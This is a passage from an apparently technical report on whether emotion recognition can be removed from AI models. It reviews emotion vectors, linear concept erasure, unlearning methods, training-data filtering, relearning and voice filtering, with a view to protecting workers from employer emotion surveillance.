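
A more selective deletion would remove the emotions a model attributes to other people and keep those that shape its own replies. Anthropic's results offer some hope that this is possible. Its researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, gave each speaker a random emotion, and extracted vectors separately for each speaker's turns. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other party's along a second set, nearly at right angles to the first. In principle, an engineer could delete the second set during Claude's replies, which would remove the representation of the user's emotion there and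 leave that of the assistant's own.

There are two obstacles to removing the user's emotion by deleting one set of directions. First, neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. Claude used the same directions for two characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so when the user is speaking, the user's emotion is in the first set, which represents the current speaker. Second, the model's attention mechanism can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so the user's emotion would still be available from the user's own message. The same is true of a transcript of a worker's call pasted into a manager's message.

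Employers may be most interested in feelings that people hide, and the evidence that models represent these is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to read a character's emotion from Claude's activity, including in dialogues where the character concealed it. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 options. But when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. They did find a representation of what they call "deflected" emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Deleting the vector for anger might not delete the representation of deflected anger.

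### Agreement and disagreement among other studies

Smaller models from other companies have similar structure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs "Feel"?*, 2025) studied how Meta's Llama-3.2-3B expresses six emotions. They wrote neutral scenarios with good, bad and indifferent outcomes, told the model to respond with each emotion in turn, and extracted a direction for each emotion. The directions for anger and disgust were close together, as were those for sadness and fear. When the researchers added a direction instead of giving the instruction, the model expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time.

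The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that produce these directions. Within each layer, they ranked the artificial neurons, the network's simple units, by how strongly each pushed the activity towards an emotion. Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply weakened the emotion signal, and switching off as many as 128 per layer weakened it only a little more. Switching off a handful of attention heads, the components that retrieve information from other tokens, also sharply weakened the signal, and switching off more had little further effect.

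A few neurons accounted for most of the effect, which might help an engineer trying to remove it, but the remaining signal was hard to remove by switching off more neurons. Wang and colleagues also measured the strength of the signal when the model expressed an emotion, not whether the model could recognise one in somebody else.

In an earlier study of recognition, *Language-specific representation of emotion-concept knowledge causally supports emotion inference* (2024), Li and colleagues found groups of neurons in a language model that corresponded to fourteen attributes of human emotion concepts. When they manipulated these neurons, the model became worse at inferring which emotion a situation would produce, and the loss was related to how important each attribute is in people's understanding of emotions. The experiment showed that a model's knowledge of emotion concepts helps it infer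 emotions, which makes the two hard to separate. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues also identified "emotion neurons" in 2025, but masking them had inconsistent or trivial effects, which suggests that other neurons carry the same information.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether straight directions describe emotions well enough. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, gave labelled Reddit comments to Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. For each pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the models' activity, and they treated pairs that were easier to distinguish as further apart. The resulting maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

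The maps were slightly curved, however, forming a V with neutral at the bottom and arousal rising as feelings became more positive or more negative. In Gemma, the differences between the 20 emotions were also spread across about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19. Part of that spread may come from the method, because the classifiers could separate most pairs of emotions almost equally well, and points that are all about the same distance apart need many dimensions. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and conclude that straight directions are a good but incomplete approximation. That is enough for steering a model, but deletion is more demanding because the model may still be able to use whatever the approximation misses.

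### Emotion vectors from faces

Anthropic worked only with text, but an employer is more likely to have video. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors in three models that accept images: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used Ekman's six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their examples came from seven sources: three sets of AI-written stories, two collections of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), one set of generated portraits, and one of generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere. For each model and source, they extracted one vector per emotion, much as Anthropic did.

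The vectors from faces made sense on inspection. Qwen3-VL's anger vector made words such as "brutal" more likely and words such as "happy" and "joy" less likely. The parts of a face that matched a vector best were often the expressive ones, such as the brow for anger and the mouth for happiness.

The vectors could also classify faces. On AffectNet photographs of the six emotions, the vector that best matched Qwen3-VL's activity agreed with the labelled emotion 51.4% of the time, while Qwen3-VL's answers agreed with it 47.6% of the time when the model was asked directly. Anyone who can see a model's internal activity can therefore identify emotions about as well as by asking the model, and could still do so if the model had learned to refuse the question.

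To test whether the vectors affect the model's answers, Xing and colleagues added them to the activity for the image tokens and asked how the person felt. In Qwen3-VL, adding a vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by an average of 4.96 on AffectNet, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Adding a vector often changed the model's explanation too. With the happiness vector, Qwen3-VL described a clear, gentle smile on a person it called uncomfortable or irritated without the vector. The disgust vector was an exception, changing the answer to "disgusted" in only 32 of 3,500 test images.

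Vectors from stories worked almost as well on photographs. Qwen3-VL's text vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.77 on AffectNet. But the text and image vectors for the same emotion pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31 across the three models (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Deleting a text vector would therefore remove only 2% to 10% of the squared length of the matching image vector, so an engineer couldn't count on one deletion to cover both. Because the text vectors affect how the model interprets faces, deleting either set might still interfere with the other, but Xing and colleagues didn't test this.

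The models also represented emotions in similar ways. Ministral-3's vectors had no selective effect in Qwen3-VL at first, because the two models use different coordinates. The researchers then recorded how both models processed the same 3,000 ordinary photographs and used the records to translate between the two sets of coordinates. After translation, Ministral-3's vectors raised the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL by 3.33. An engineer might therefore be able to find emotion vectors once and translate them for later models, though nobody has shown that translated vectors work for deletion.

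### Deleting the directions

Xing and colleagues removed all six vectors from Qwen3-VL at once. Because the vectors are measured from their own mean, they add up to zero. Any one of them can therefore be calculated from the other five, and together they span only five dimensions. If the columns of a matrix B are five perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those dimensions, the deletion replaces each activity h with h − hBBᵀ, which removes five of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers then compared the model's accuracy after this deletion with its accuracy after deleting five random dimensions.

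| What they deleted | RAF-DB accuracy | AffectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| One emotion vector (average of six tests) | 0.946 | 0.902 |
| Half of the component in the five-dimensional span | 0.938 | 0.901 |
| The whole five-dimensional span | 0.814 | 0.781 |
| Five random dimensions | 0.988 | 0.990 |

The comparison with random dimensions is good evidence that Qwen3-VL normally uses these directions to recognise emotions. But accuracy after the full deletion was far above the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven answers (the six emotions and neutral). On RAF-DB, correct answers fell from about 272 out of 274 to 223. Xing and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to recognition but don't contain all the information it depends on.

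The test images were unusually easy because the experiment used only photographs that Qwen3-VL had classified correctly in an earlier run, up to 50 for each answer. This is why accuracy without deletion was almost perfect. On AffectNet images chosen without this filter, the model was right less than half the time. A clear expression probably gives the model several clues, so it can lose some and still answer correctly. Deletion might do more damage on the ambiguous faces that are common in real meetings, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

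The researchers also deleted the directions at only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and only from the image tokens. By that layer, the question tokens may already have copied information about the face, which the deletion didn't touch. Two of the steering results make this likely. Steering Qwen3-VL had a stronger effect at layers 9 to 18 than at layer 24, where the deletion took place, and adding an emotion vector just before the answer worked nearly as well as adding it to the image. Deleting the directions at every layer and from every token might remove much more, but it would also affect more of the model's processing of ordinary text.

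The same paper doesn't include a test of what other abilities a model loses when its emotion directions are deleted. It does include a steering experiment, in which the researchers applied emotion vectors to Qwen3-VL on RAF-DB. The model's answers about emotion changed for 47% of images on average, while its answers about gender changed for only 2%. This is limited evidence that deletion would do little harm to other abilities, because steering is a different intervention and gender has little to do with emotion. On the more closely related question of whether the situation was safe or dangerous, adding anger or fear pushed the answer towards "dangerous" and adding happiness pushed it towards "safe". A model without these directions might therefore be worse at noticing a threat.

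Here too, Qwen3-VL became less accurate after the deletion but still labelled every face, because the test took the most likely of the seven answers. On AffectNet, the number of wrong labels rose from about 4 to 62 out of 283. Some of the new errors may have been "neutral", which assigns no emotion.

### Two datasets, two versions of disgust

Xing and colleagues found that emotion vectors depended more on the source of the examples used to compute them than on the choice of model. They ranked pairs of emotions by how similar their vectors were, then compared the rankings from different sets of vectors. The median agreement was 0.95 between models using the same source of examples and 0.66 between sources used with the same model.

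Most of the disagreement came from RAF-DB, particularly from disgust and fear. In the AffectNet vectors, disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise, pairs that people also tend to confuse. In the RAF-DB vectors, disgust was nearer to happiness and fear was nearer to anger in all three models.

The images that best matched each disgust vector in Qwen3-VL show the difference. Of the top 50 AffectNet images, 80% were labelled "disgust" and 18% "anger". Of the top 50 RAF-DB images, only 8% were labelled "disgust", while 46% were labelled "happiness" and 44% "neutral". The RAF-DB vector was still of some use, because the researchers could identify 60% of the disgusted faces from the model's activity when they compared the scores for all six emotions. Xing and colleagues suggest that the two collections emphasise different visual forms of disgust, but they couldn't identify the features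 responsible.

Deleting "disgust" using RAF-DB would therefore remove something different from deleting it using AffectNet. In a separate check, classifiers built from RAF-DB vectors labelled 38% to 42% of AffectNet faces correctly, compared with 17% for guessing. The two datasets share information, but a deletion based on one could leave much of what the other captures, and workers' faces on webcams may not resemble the faces in either.

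Combining sources might help. Xing and colleagues averaged the vectors from all three models and seven sources to find a shared emotion space of at most five dimensions. They then split Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into parts inside and outside this space and steered the model with each at equal strength. The part inside raised the matching emotion by 5.39, slightly more than the original vectors did. The part outside raised it by 1.00, compared with 0.19 for a random direction. Most of the effect therefore comes from the shared space, but some emotion information remains outside it.

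### What linear erasure guarantees

The deletions above are simple forms of concept erasure, which means changing a model's internal activity or weights so that nobody can read or use a chosen concept. There is an exact mathematical condition for when erasure succeeds against linear classifiers. A linear classifier reads a label, such as "angry" or "not angry", from the activity x by computing a score, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the average activity is the same for both labels, no linear classifier trained in the usual way can do better than one that ignores the activity and gives every example the same score.

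To prove this, let μ be the shared average. A linear classifier with weights w and bias b then has an average score of w·μ + b on both the angry examples and the others. Training minimises a penalty for wrong scores, and the usual penalties are convex (they curve upwards), so the average penalty over a range of scores is never smaller than the penalty at the average score. The classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving every example the score w·μ + b, regardless of its activity. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can beat a constant score.

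Deleting one direction, the difference between the two class averages, is enough to erase a label with two values. A label with k values needs at most k − 1 directions. The best-known method built on this result is LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. Plain deletion can change a model's activity more than necessary, because the numbers in that activity vary together. LEACE rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, deletes the directions correlated with the label, and then reverses the scaling. This alters the activity less than any other linear change that makes the class averages equal. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to each layer of a language model in turn to remove information about parts of speech.

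By this standard, the deletion in Qwen3-VL was incomplete even as a linear erasure. The model chose among seven answers, so making all the class averages equal could require deleting six directions, and Xing and colleagues deleted five. Like Anthropic, they had also removed the main directions of neutral variation from their vectors, so any difference between emotions along those directions survived. They were testing whether the vectors contribute to recognition, which didn't require complete erasure. Their result therefore doesn't measure the most that linear erasure could achieve.

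### Why a model can still recover the label

Information can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose a model records two facts about a remark. The first, a, is +1 if the words are friendly and −1 if they are hostile. The second, b, is +1 if the tone of voice is friendly and −1 if it is hostile. The label is their product, which is +1 if words and tone match, so that the speaker seems to mean it, and −1 if they clash, as in sarcasm. All four combinations are equally common.

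| Words (a) | Tone (b) | Label (a × b) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1, sincere |
| −1 | −1 | +1, sincere |
| +1 | −1 | −1, sarcastic or joking |
| −1 | +1 | −1, sarcastic or joking |

The two sincere cases average to (0, 0), and so do the other two. Because the averages are equal, the data already meet the condition for linear erasure, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers in each case still recovers the label every time.

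A neural network can easily do the equivalent. The quantity |a + b| − 1 is +1 when the two numbers match and −1 when they don't, and two ordinary neurons can compute |a + b|. The layers after the erasure contain thousands of neurons, so a model could rebuild the label from what remains if it had learned to combine the features this way.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it covers the penalty that training minimises, not the number of correct answers. In the example, the linear rule "call it sincere if a + b is greater than 1" gets three of the four cases right. Ordinary training wouldn't find this rule, but somebody determined to recover the label might.

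How much this matters in practice depends on how heavily real models rely on such combinations. Choi and Weber's finding that emotion representations are only slightly curved suggests that linear methods can capture much of them. But the accuracy that remained in Qwen3-VL has at least three possible explanations. The model may have combined features that were harmless separately, as in the example. It may have used ordinary linear directions that the five dimensions missed. Or the information may already have moved to tokens that the deletion didn't reach. The experiment doesn't distinguish among these explanations, which call for different remedies.

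Newer methods address different weaknesses of LEACE. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps the same linear guarantee but preserves the activity's correlation with a second label that the engineer chooses. An engineer might use it to erase the emotion in a customer's recording but keep the urgency of the request. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2025) targets nonlinear traces as well. As its title suggests, this stronger protection also removes other information from the activity. For emotion that loss could be large, because ordinary language depends so much on valence.

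A more decisive experiment would erase emotion at every layer and from every token, using examples from several sources, and test the model on images that were not preselected as easy. It would also train nonlinear classifiers to try to recover emotion from the remaining activity, and test the same altered model on ordinary tasks that depend on feelings, such as summarising a grievance or answering a user in distress. Even if the erasure passed these tests, an employer running its own copy of the model could switch it off, which is one reason to try changing the weights or the training data instead.

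## Unlearning emotion recognition and filtering training data

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove a certain ability or the influence of certain data, whereas filtering removes examples from the data before training. Researchers have used both methods to remove much of language models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Nobody appears to have published a test of either method for removing emotion recognition from a general-purpose model.

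### A set to forget and a set to retain

An engineer starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The engineer then trains the model further to minimise a combined penalty, L = L_forget + λ·L_retain. L_forget is large while the model still does well on the forget set, L_retain grows as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. A small λ makes the forgetting more thorough but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

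Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) show in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* how much the retain set matters. They trained a system to sort Italian speech into seven emotions, then made it unlearn 30 of its training recordings, as a speaker might request for privacy. When they trained it only to do badly on those 30, its accuracy on new speakers fell from 90% to 23%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing. When they also trained it on the remaining recordings (the retain set), accuracy on new speakers stayed at 89%, while accuracy on the 30 fell to 13%.

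Ren and colleagues wanted the system to keep recognising emotions, so they did not test removing that ability. But one of their comparisons shows why deleting data differs from removing an ability. A system never trained on the 30 recordings still scored 96% on them, because it had learned the same skill from about 3,000 other recordings.

Under the standard definition of unlearning, which Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) explain in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, an unlearned model should be almost indistinguishable from one trained without the data to be removed, called the forget set. Formally, for any set of possible models B, the probability that either procedure (unlearning or training without the forget set) produces a model in B may be at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. An engineer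 can't apply this standard to emotion recognition without knowing which training examples produced the ability, and a general-purpose model may have learned it from a large share of its training data.

### Erasure of Language Memory

Some methods target a subject instead of a list of examples. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, developed one called Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM. It relies on the fact that a language model can imitate both an expert and a novice. ELM trains the model to write about the chosen subject more like its own imitation of a novice:

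1. The engineer collects texts on the subject. For biosecurity, the researchers used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters.
2. At each point in a text, the model computes the probability of every possible next token x three times: with no introduction, after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents the writer as a novice.
3. These give a target probability, P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η, where η sets the strength of the erasure.
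4. The engineer trains small additional weight tables, mostly in the model's early layers, until the model's predictions match the target without any introduction.
5. On the retain set, the engineer trains the model to keep its original predictions.

Suppose an engineer applied ELM to emotion, and the model had to complete "She slammed down the phone. She was". Suppose it gives "angry" a probability of 60% and "busy" 40%. After the expert introduction, these become 80% and 20%, and after the novice introduction, 40% and 60%. With η = 1, "angry" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3 and "busy" gets 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2. Rescaling these weights to add up to 100% gives a target of 20% for "angry" and 80% for "busy".

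For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues added a third penalty that keeps the model's writing fluent when someone asks about the erased subject. They tested ELM with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where guessing would get 25% right, and with MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
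|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2% → 33.3% | 45.3% → 26.6% | 62.1% → 57.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% |

These are large losses on the target subjects, while general knowledge scores fell by about two to five points. ELM probably wouldn't do as well on emotion, because it needs the expert and the novice to write differently. People have to study virology to write a virology paper, but they don't have to study psychology to know that a woman who slams down the phone is probably angry. The ratio of the two probabilities would then be close to 1, and the target would barely differ from the original. The engineer could instead describe a writer who can't tell how anybody feels, but the training data probably contains few such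 writers for the model to imitate.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to change fewer weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PISCES, which edits the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. The researchers look for features that promote words related to the concept being erased, check them by hand, and then reverse those features in the weights that contain them most strongly.

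Gur-Arieh and colleagues used PISCES to erase concepts such as Harry Potter and guns. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, PISCES and another method, ELM, removed about the same amount of knowledge of the target. But after PISCES, the model kept 84% of its original accuracy on similar topics and 97% on MMLU, compared with 54% and 89% after ELM. PISCES depends on finding features that clearly belong to one concept, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that "concept" is itself hard to define. An engineer might find that a feature for anger also responds to danger, injustice or loud noise.

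*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes EMBER, a method that edits token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. EMBER finds directions shared by a small group of tokens and subtracts those linked to the concept being erased. Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 concepts, including World War II and cannabis. Adding EMBER to an older method, RMU, cut Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts from 43.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on similar topics rose from 72.4% to 80.8%. But accuracy on open-ended questions about the erased concepts also rose, from 7.3% to 12.0%, so erasure was slightly worse by that measure.

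After RMU alone, Gemma could rarely produce a correct answer about an erased concept, but it could often pick one from a list. This difference matters for emotion recognition because a manager who asks whether a worker sounded calm, sad or angry is giving the model a list.

EMBER edits only tokens that appear in its sample of text about the concept and not in its sample of neutral text. These tokens make up at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. The method works for "Hogwarts", which rarely appears outside discussions of Harry Potter. Words such as "happy" and "upset" appear in all kinds of writing, and EMBER would leave unchanged any that turned up in the neutral sample.

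### The nearest test on emotion

In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reported the closest published experiment to removing emotion recognition by unlearning. They trained a small image classifier only to recognize emotions, using RAF-DB, the collection of faces that Xing and colleagues also used, and then made it forget "fear". Their method, LOFT, inserts a small matrix before the classifier's last layer. The matrix keeps the feature directions that best describe the other faces and discards those that best describe the frightened ones.

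Accuracy on frightened faces fell from 56.76% to zero, while accuracy on the other six categories fell only from 85.10% to 84.90%. A classifier retrained from scratch without any frightened faces scored exactly the same on both, so the result is perfect by the usual measures of unlearning.

This method offers less protection to workers. The classifier must still choose one of the other six labels, so it mislabels a frightened employee. An engineer could remove the other emotions too, but a classifier that can only output "neutral" has no purpose, and it would be simpler not to install it. Anyone with access to the full system could also take out the matrix, unless the developer had merged it into the next layer, as Fang and colleagues recommend.

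Another test of LOFT used a translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, which does a broader task than sorting faces. The goal was to make the model forget how to translate Lithuanian but not Czech. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, its score fell from 17.54 to 13.04 for Lithuanian and from 27.63 to 22.88 for Czech. Both languages lost about the same number of points, though Lithuanian lost a larger share of its score. LOFT may therefore have separated fear from other faces so cleanly largely because the face classifier was simple.

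### Why emotion is harder to remove than hazardous biology

Emotion is harder to isolate in training data than specialist biology, which has its own vocabulary and appears mostly in scientific writing. Emotion appears in novels, reviews, news reports, text messages and wedding photographs, and people express it in many ways. An angry person may be "livid" or "seeing red", or may write "Fine. Do whatever you want." An engineer can put some of these expressions in a forget set but can't list them all.

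A model can also infer an emotion from events. Someone who reads "she lost her job on Friday and her rent is due on Monday" can tell that she is probably worried, though the sentence contains no emotion word. To draw the same conclusion, a model needs only the facts that people pay rent from their wages and don't want to lose their homes. An engineer who erased those facts would leave the model with very little knowledge of ordinary life.

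Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe the same problem for dangerous knowledge. A model that has unlearned one way of making a chemical may reconstruct it from harmless facts it kept. They consider unlearning most promising for removing specific, identifiable data, and much less reliable for controlling what a model can do. The missing steps in hazardous biology are often obscure, whereas the facts that connect a lost job with worry are common knowledge.

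The tests of ELM also differed from emotion recognition because they measured recall of facts learned during training, such as the properties of a virus. To recognize emotion in a manager's recording, a model has to draw a conclusion from new evidence. Forgetting facts about anger, such as its effect on heart rate, might not stop a model from recognizing anger in a voice.

In the workplace grievance described earlier, the employee's statement that she is scared belongs in both the forget set and the retain set, because it reveals an emotion but an accurate summary needs it. The two penalties push the same predictions in opposite directions, and λ only determines which penalty outweighs the other. Marino and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem whenever the same output is harmful in one context and useful in another.

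### Concepts that return under a description

Evidence from image generators suggests that erasing a name can leave much of the concept behind. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and company logos. They asked for each erased concept by name, then with descriptions that avoided the name. One description of a dog was "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor".

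MACE, the method that best erased objects by name, kept the object out of 98.6% of images when the prompt named it, but out of only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description. It is fairer to compare these rates with those of the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it also sometimes failed to draw the object.

| Prompt | Images showing the object, unmodified model | Images showing the object, after MACE |
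|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% |

MACE therefore prevented almost 99% of the erased concept's appearances when prompts named it, but only about 62% when prompts described it at length. Erasure also affected related concepts more than unrelated ones. Before it, the model drew both similar and unrelated objects correctly in about 94% of images. Afterward, it did so in 91.6% of images for unrelated objects but only 79.4% for similar ones. For instance, erasing "bicycle" made it harder to generate an image of a motorbike.

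By analogy, a model that had unlearned the word "anger" might still respond to a description of an angry person, and might become worse at describing pain or urgency. But the analogy is loose. The generators turned words into pictures, whereas an employer wants to turn a face or voice into a label. None of the five domains covers emotions, and several of the methods redirect a concept's name to something else, so descriptions are an obvious weakness. The pattern also disappeared for celebrities, because the original model could seldom draw the right person from a description. *EMMA*'s results are a good reason to test any emotion removal with indirect evidence, but they don't show how much of the ability would survive.

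### Filtering the training data

A model can't have knowledge to unlearn if it never acquired it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after removing text that could teach them about biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers and similar texts. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed, which was about 92% of the total.
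2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged to be about the dangerous subject.

For the main phase of training, the researchers used only the keyword search, which removed 8.42% of documents. For a shorter final phase, they compared the keyword search, which removed 9.36%, with the full two-stage filter, which removed 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

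The filtered models could still use information they were given. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, these models answered about as well as the ordinary one. A manager could get around the filtering in the same way, by pasting in a guide to the signs of anger and asking whether a transcript matches it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In their tests on medicine, this reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect was stronger in larger models. For the largest, filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, meaning that computation became that much less effective at teaching the model medicine. With enough training, the method worked despite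 errors in choosing which tokens to remove. This would be useful for emotion, where even human annotators disagree.

### What an emotion filter would have to delete

A keyword filter for emotion would remove far more text than one for biology. If it removed every document containing two words from a list that included "happy", "afraid", "love" and "upset", it would remove most novels, many news reports and a large share of private correspondence. Nobody has published an estimate of how much text would be lost, but the remaining training data would include little of how people talk to one another.

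Removing single tokens would keep more of the training text. For example, the developer could hide the word "furious" in "he was furious and threw his badge on the desk" and keep the rest. But the model would still learn that people throw things after an insult and apologise the next day. It might learn most of the concept of anger without the word, which a manager could then supply in the prompt.

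O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. They contrast their success with two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text didn't consistently make models harder to misuse. Emotion recognition is an ability, so it doesn't fit either category exactly. But it probably comes from a very large part of the data, and they expect filtering to fail in such cases.

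A narrower filter seems more feasible. It would keep ordinary text and remove only examples that pair a face or voice with an emotion, such as labelled recordings and photographs with captions that mention feelings. The model would still be able to interpret a grieving customer's email, but it would have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise grief in a voice. This filter would also follow the Commission's distinction between biometric data and text.

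Filtering might not be enough, though. Xing and colleagues found that emotion vectors from written stories changed how a model interpreted photographed faces, so its knowledge of emotion from text is connected to its knowledge of faces. A model that can describe a face as having lowered brows and tight lips, and has read that angry people look like this, could recognise anger without seeing a labelled example. A developer would have to train a model on filtered data to find out, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text.

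### Relearning

Further training can restore an ability that a model has unlearned. Researchers call this relearning. It often takes much less effort than learning from scratch, because many unlearning methods suppress knowledge without removing all of it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have undone earlier safeguards.

Suslik and colleagues recently trained each altered model on a small set of paragraphs about the erased concept and then repeated the multiple-choice test. With earlier methods, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recovered to between 70% and 76% accuracy. With EMBER and a related edit to the feed-forward layers, it reached only 35%, ten points above guessing. The gains on Gemma were smaller.

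Filtering has withstood much longer attempts to restore what was removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models still resisted relearning the target subject after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. The two studies used different models, subjects and amounts of training, so their results don't show how much better filtering is than EMBER. No defence tested in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training combined with a document containing the answer.

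O'Brien and colleagues point out that even 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. They expect that an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good data, since the biology texts and questions they used, together with their companion datasets, cost more than $200,000 to make. Data for training emotion recognition is much easier to obtain. RAF-DB alone contains 12,271 labelled training images, and researchers have published many other collections of faces and voices. An employer would need access to the model's weights, or a provider that let it train the model further, but it wouldn't need to collect secret or dangerous information.

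### Unlearning as a way to comply with the AI Act

Marino and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to connect unlearning with the AI Act. They went through the Act's requirements and found six possible uses:

- improving accuracy by removing the influence of mislabelled or outdated data
- reducing bias
- protecting confidential training data from attackers
- undoing data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data
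- reducing other risks from what generative models produce, such as bad medical advice
- preventing copies of copyrighted works in a model's output

Marino and colleagues don't discuss the bans in Article 5 or say why they leave them out. They do explain why they omit two other subjects. They think unlearning can't repair a breach of the Act's rules on training data, because those rules apply to the dataset itself, and they note that other researchers have already covered data protection. A likely reason for omitting Article 5 is that they concentrate on duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, which a provider can meet by improving a model. Article 5 instead forbids certain practices, and an employer can comply by not engaging in them.

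The fifth use is the closest to removing emotion recognition, and their doubts are most relevant to it. They say that broad concepts are hard to turn into a forget set, that a model may rebuild what it lost from the rest of its training, and that attempts to prevent this can destroy useful knowledge. They ask researchers to solve these problems and lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a means of compliance.

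Their first use could even improve emotion recognition instead of removing it. From December 2027, the emotion recognition systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider could meet that requirement by making its system unlearn mislabelled faces.

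## Withholding tone of voice, faces or the product feature

A company can also withhold evidence of emotion from a model, or withhold the model's output from customers, without changing what the model has learned. It can alter a worker's voice to mask the tone before the model receives it, send only the words, or stop selling the emotion score. These measures are easier to implement than removing a model's knowledge of anger, and Microsoft has already withdrawn one emotion feature.

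### Filtering emotion out of a voice

A speech filter splits a recording into components, changes those that express emotion and puts the sound back together. The main components are the pitch, the noisy part of the sound (as in a breathy voice) and the spectral envelope, which describes how strong each range of frequencies is. The envelope is hard to change well because it distinguishes "ee" from "oh" but also varies when a speaker is tense. The filter has to change it enough to hide the emotion while keeping the words intelligible.

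In *Emotionless* (2019), Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle described a filter they built at Imperial College London for users of voice assistants. A program measures the three components every five milliseconds. A neural network then converts the envelope of emotional speech into that of neutral speech, and the program generates a new recording.

The neural network is a CycleGAN, which can learn from angry and neutral recordings that don't match word for word. One part converts emotional speech to neutral and another converts it back, while two more are trained to distinguish converted speech from real speech. Training minimises L = L_adv + λ·L_cyc. L_adv is high when the converted speech is easy to detect, L_cyc is high when converting a recording there and back fails to restore the original, and λ sets the weight of L_cyc.

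The second penalty helps preserve the words, but it may also preserve the emotion. The network can restore an angry recording from its neutral version only if the neutral version keeps some trace of the anger. A filter trained this way could therefore hide anger from one recogniser but leave enough for another to detect.

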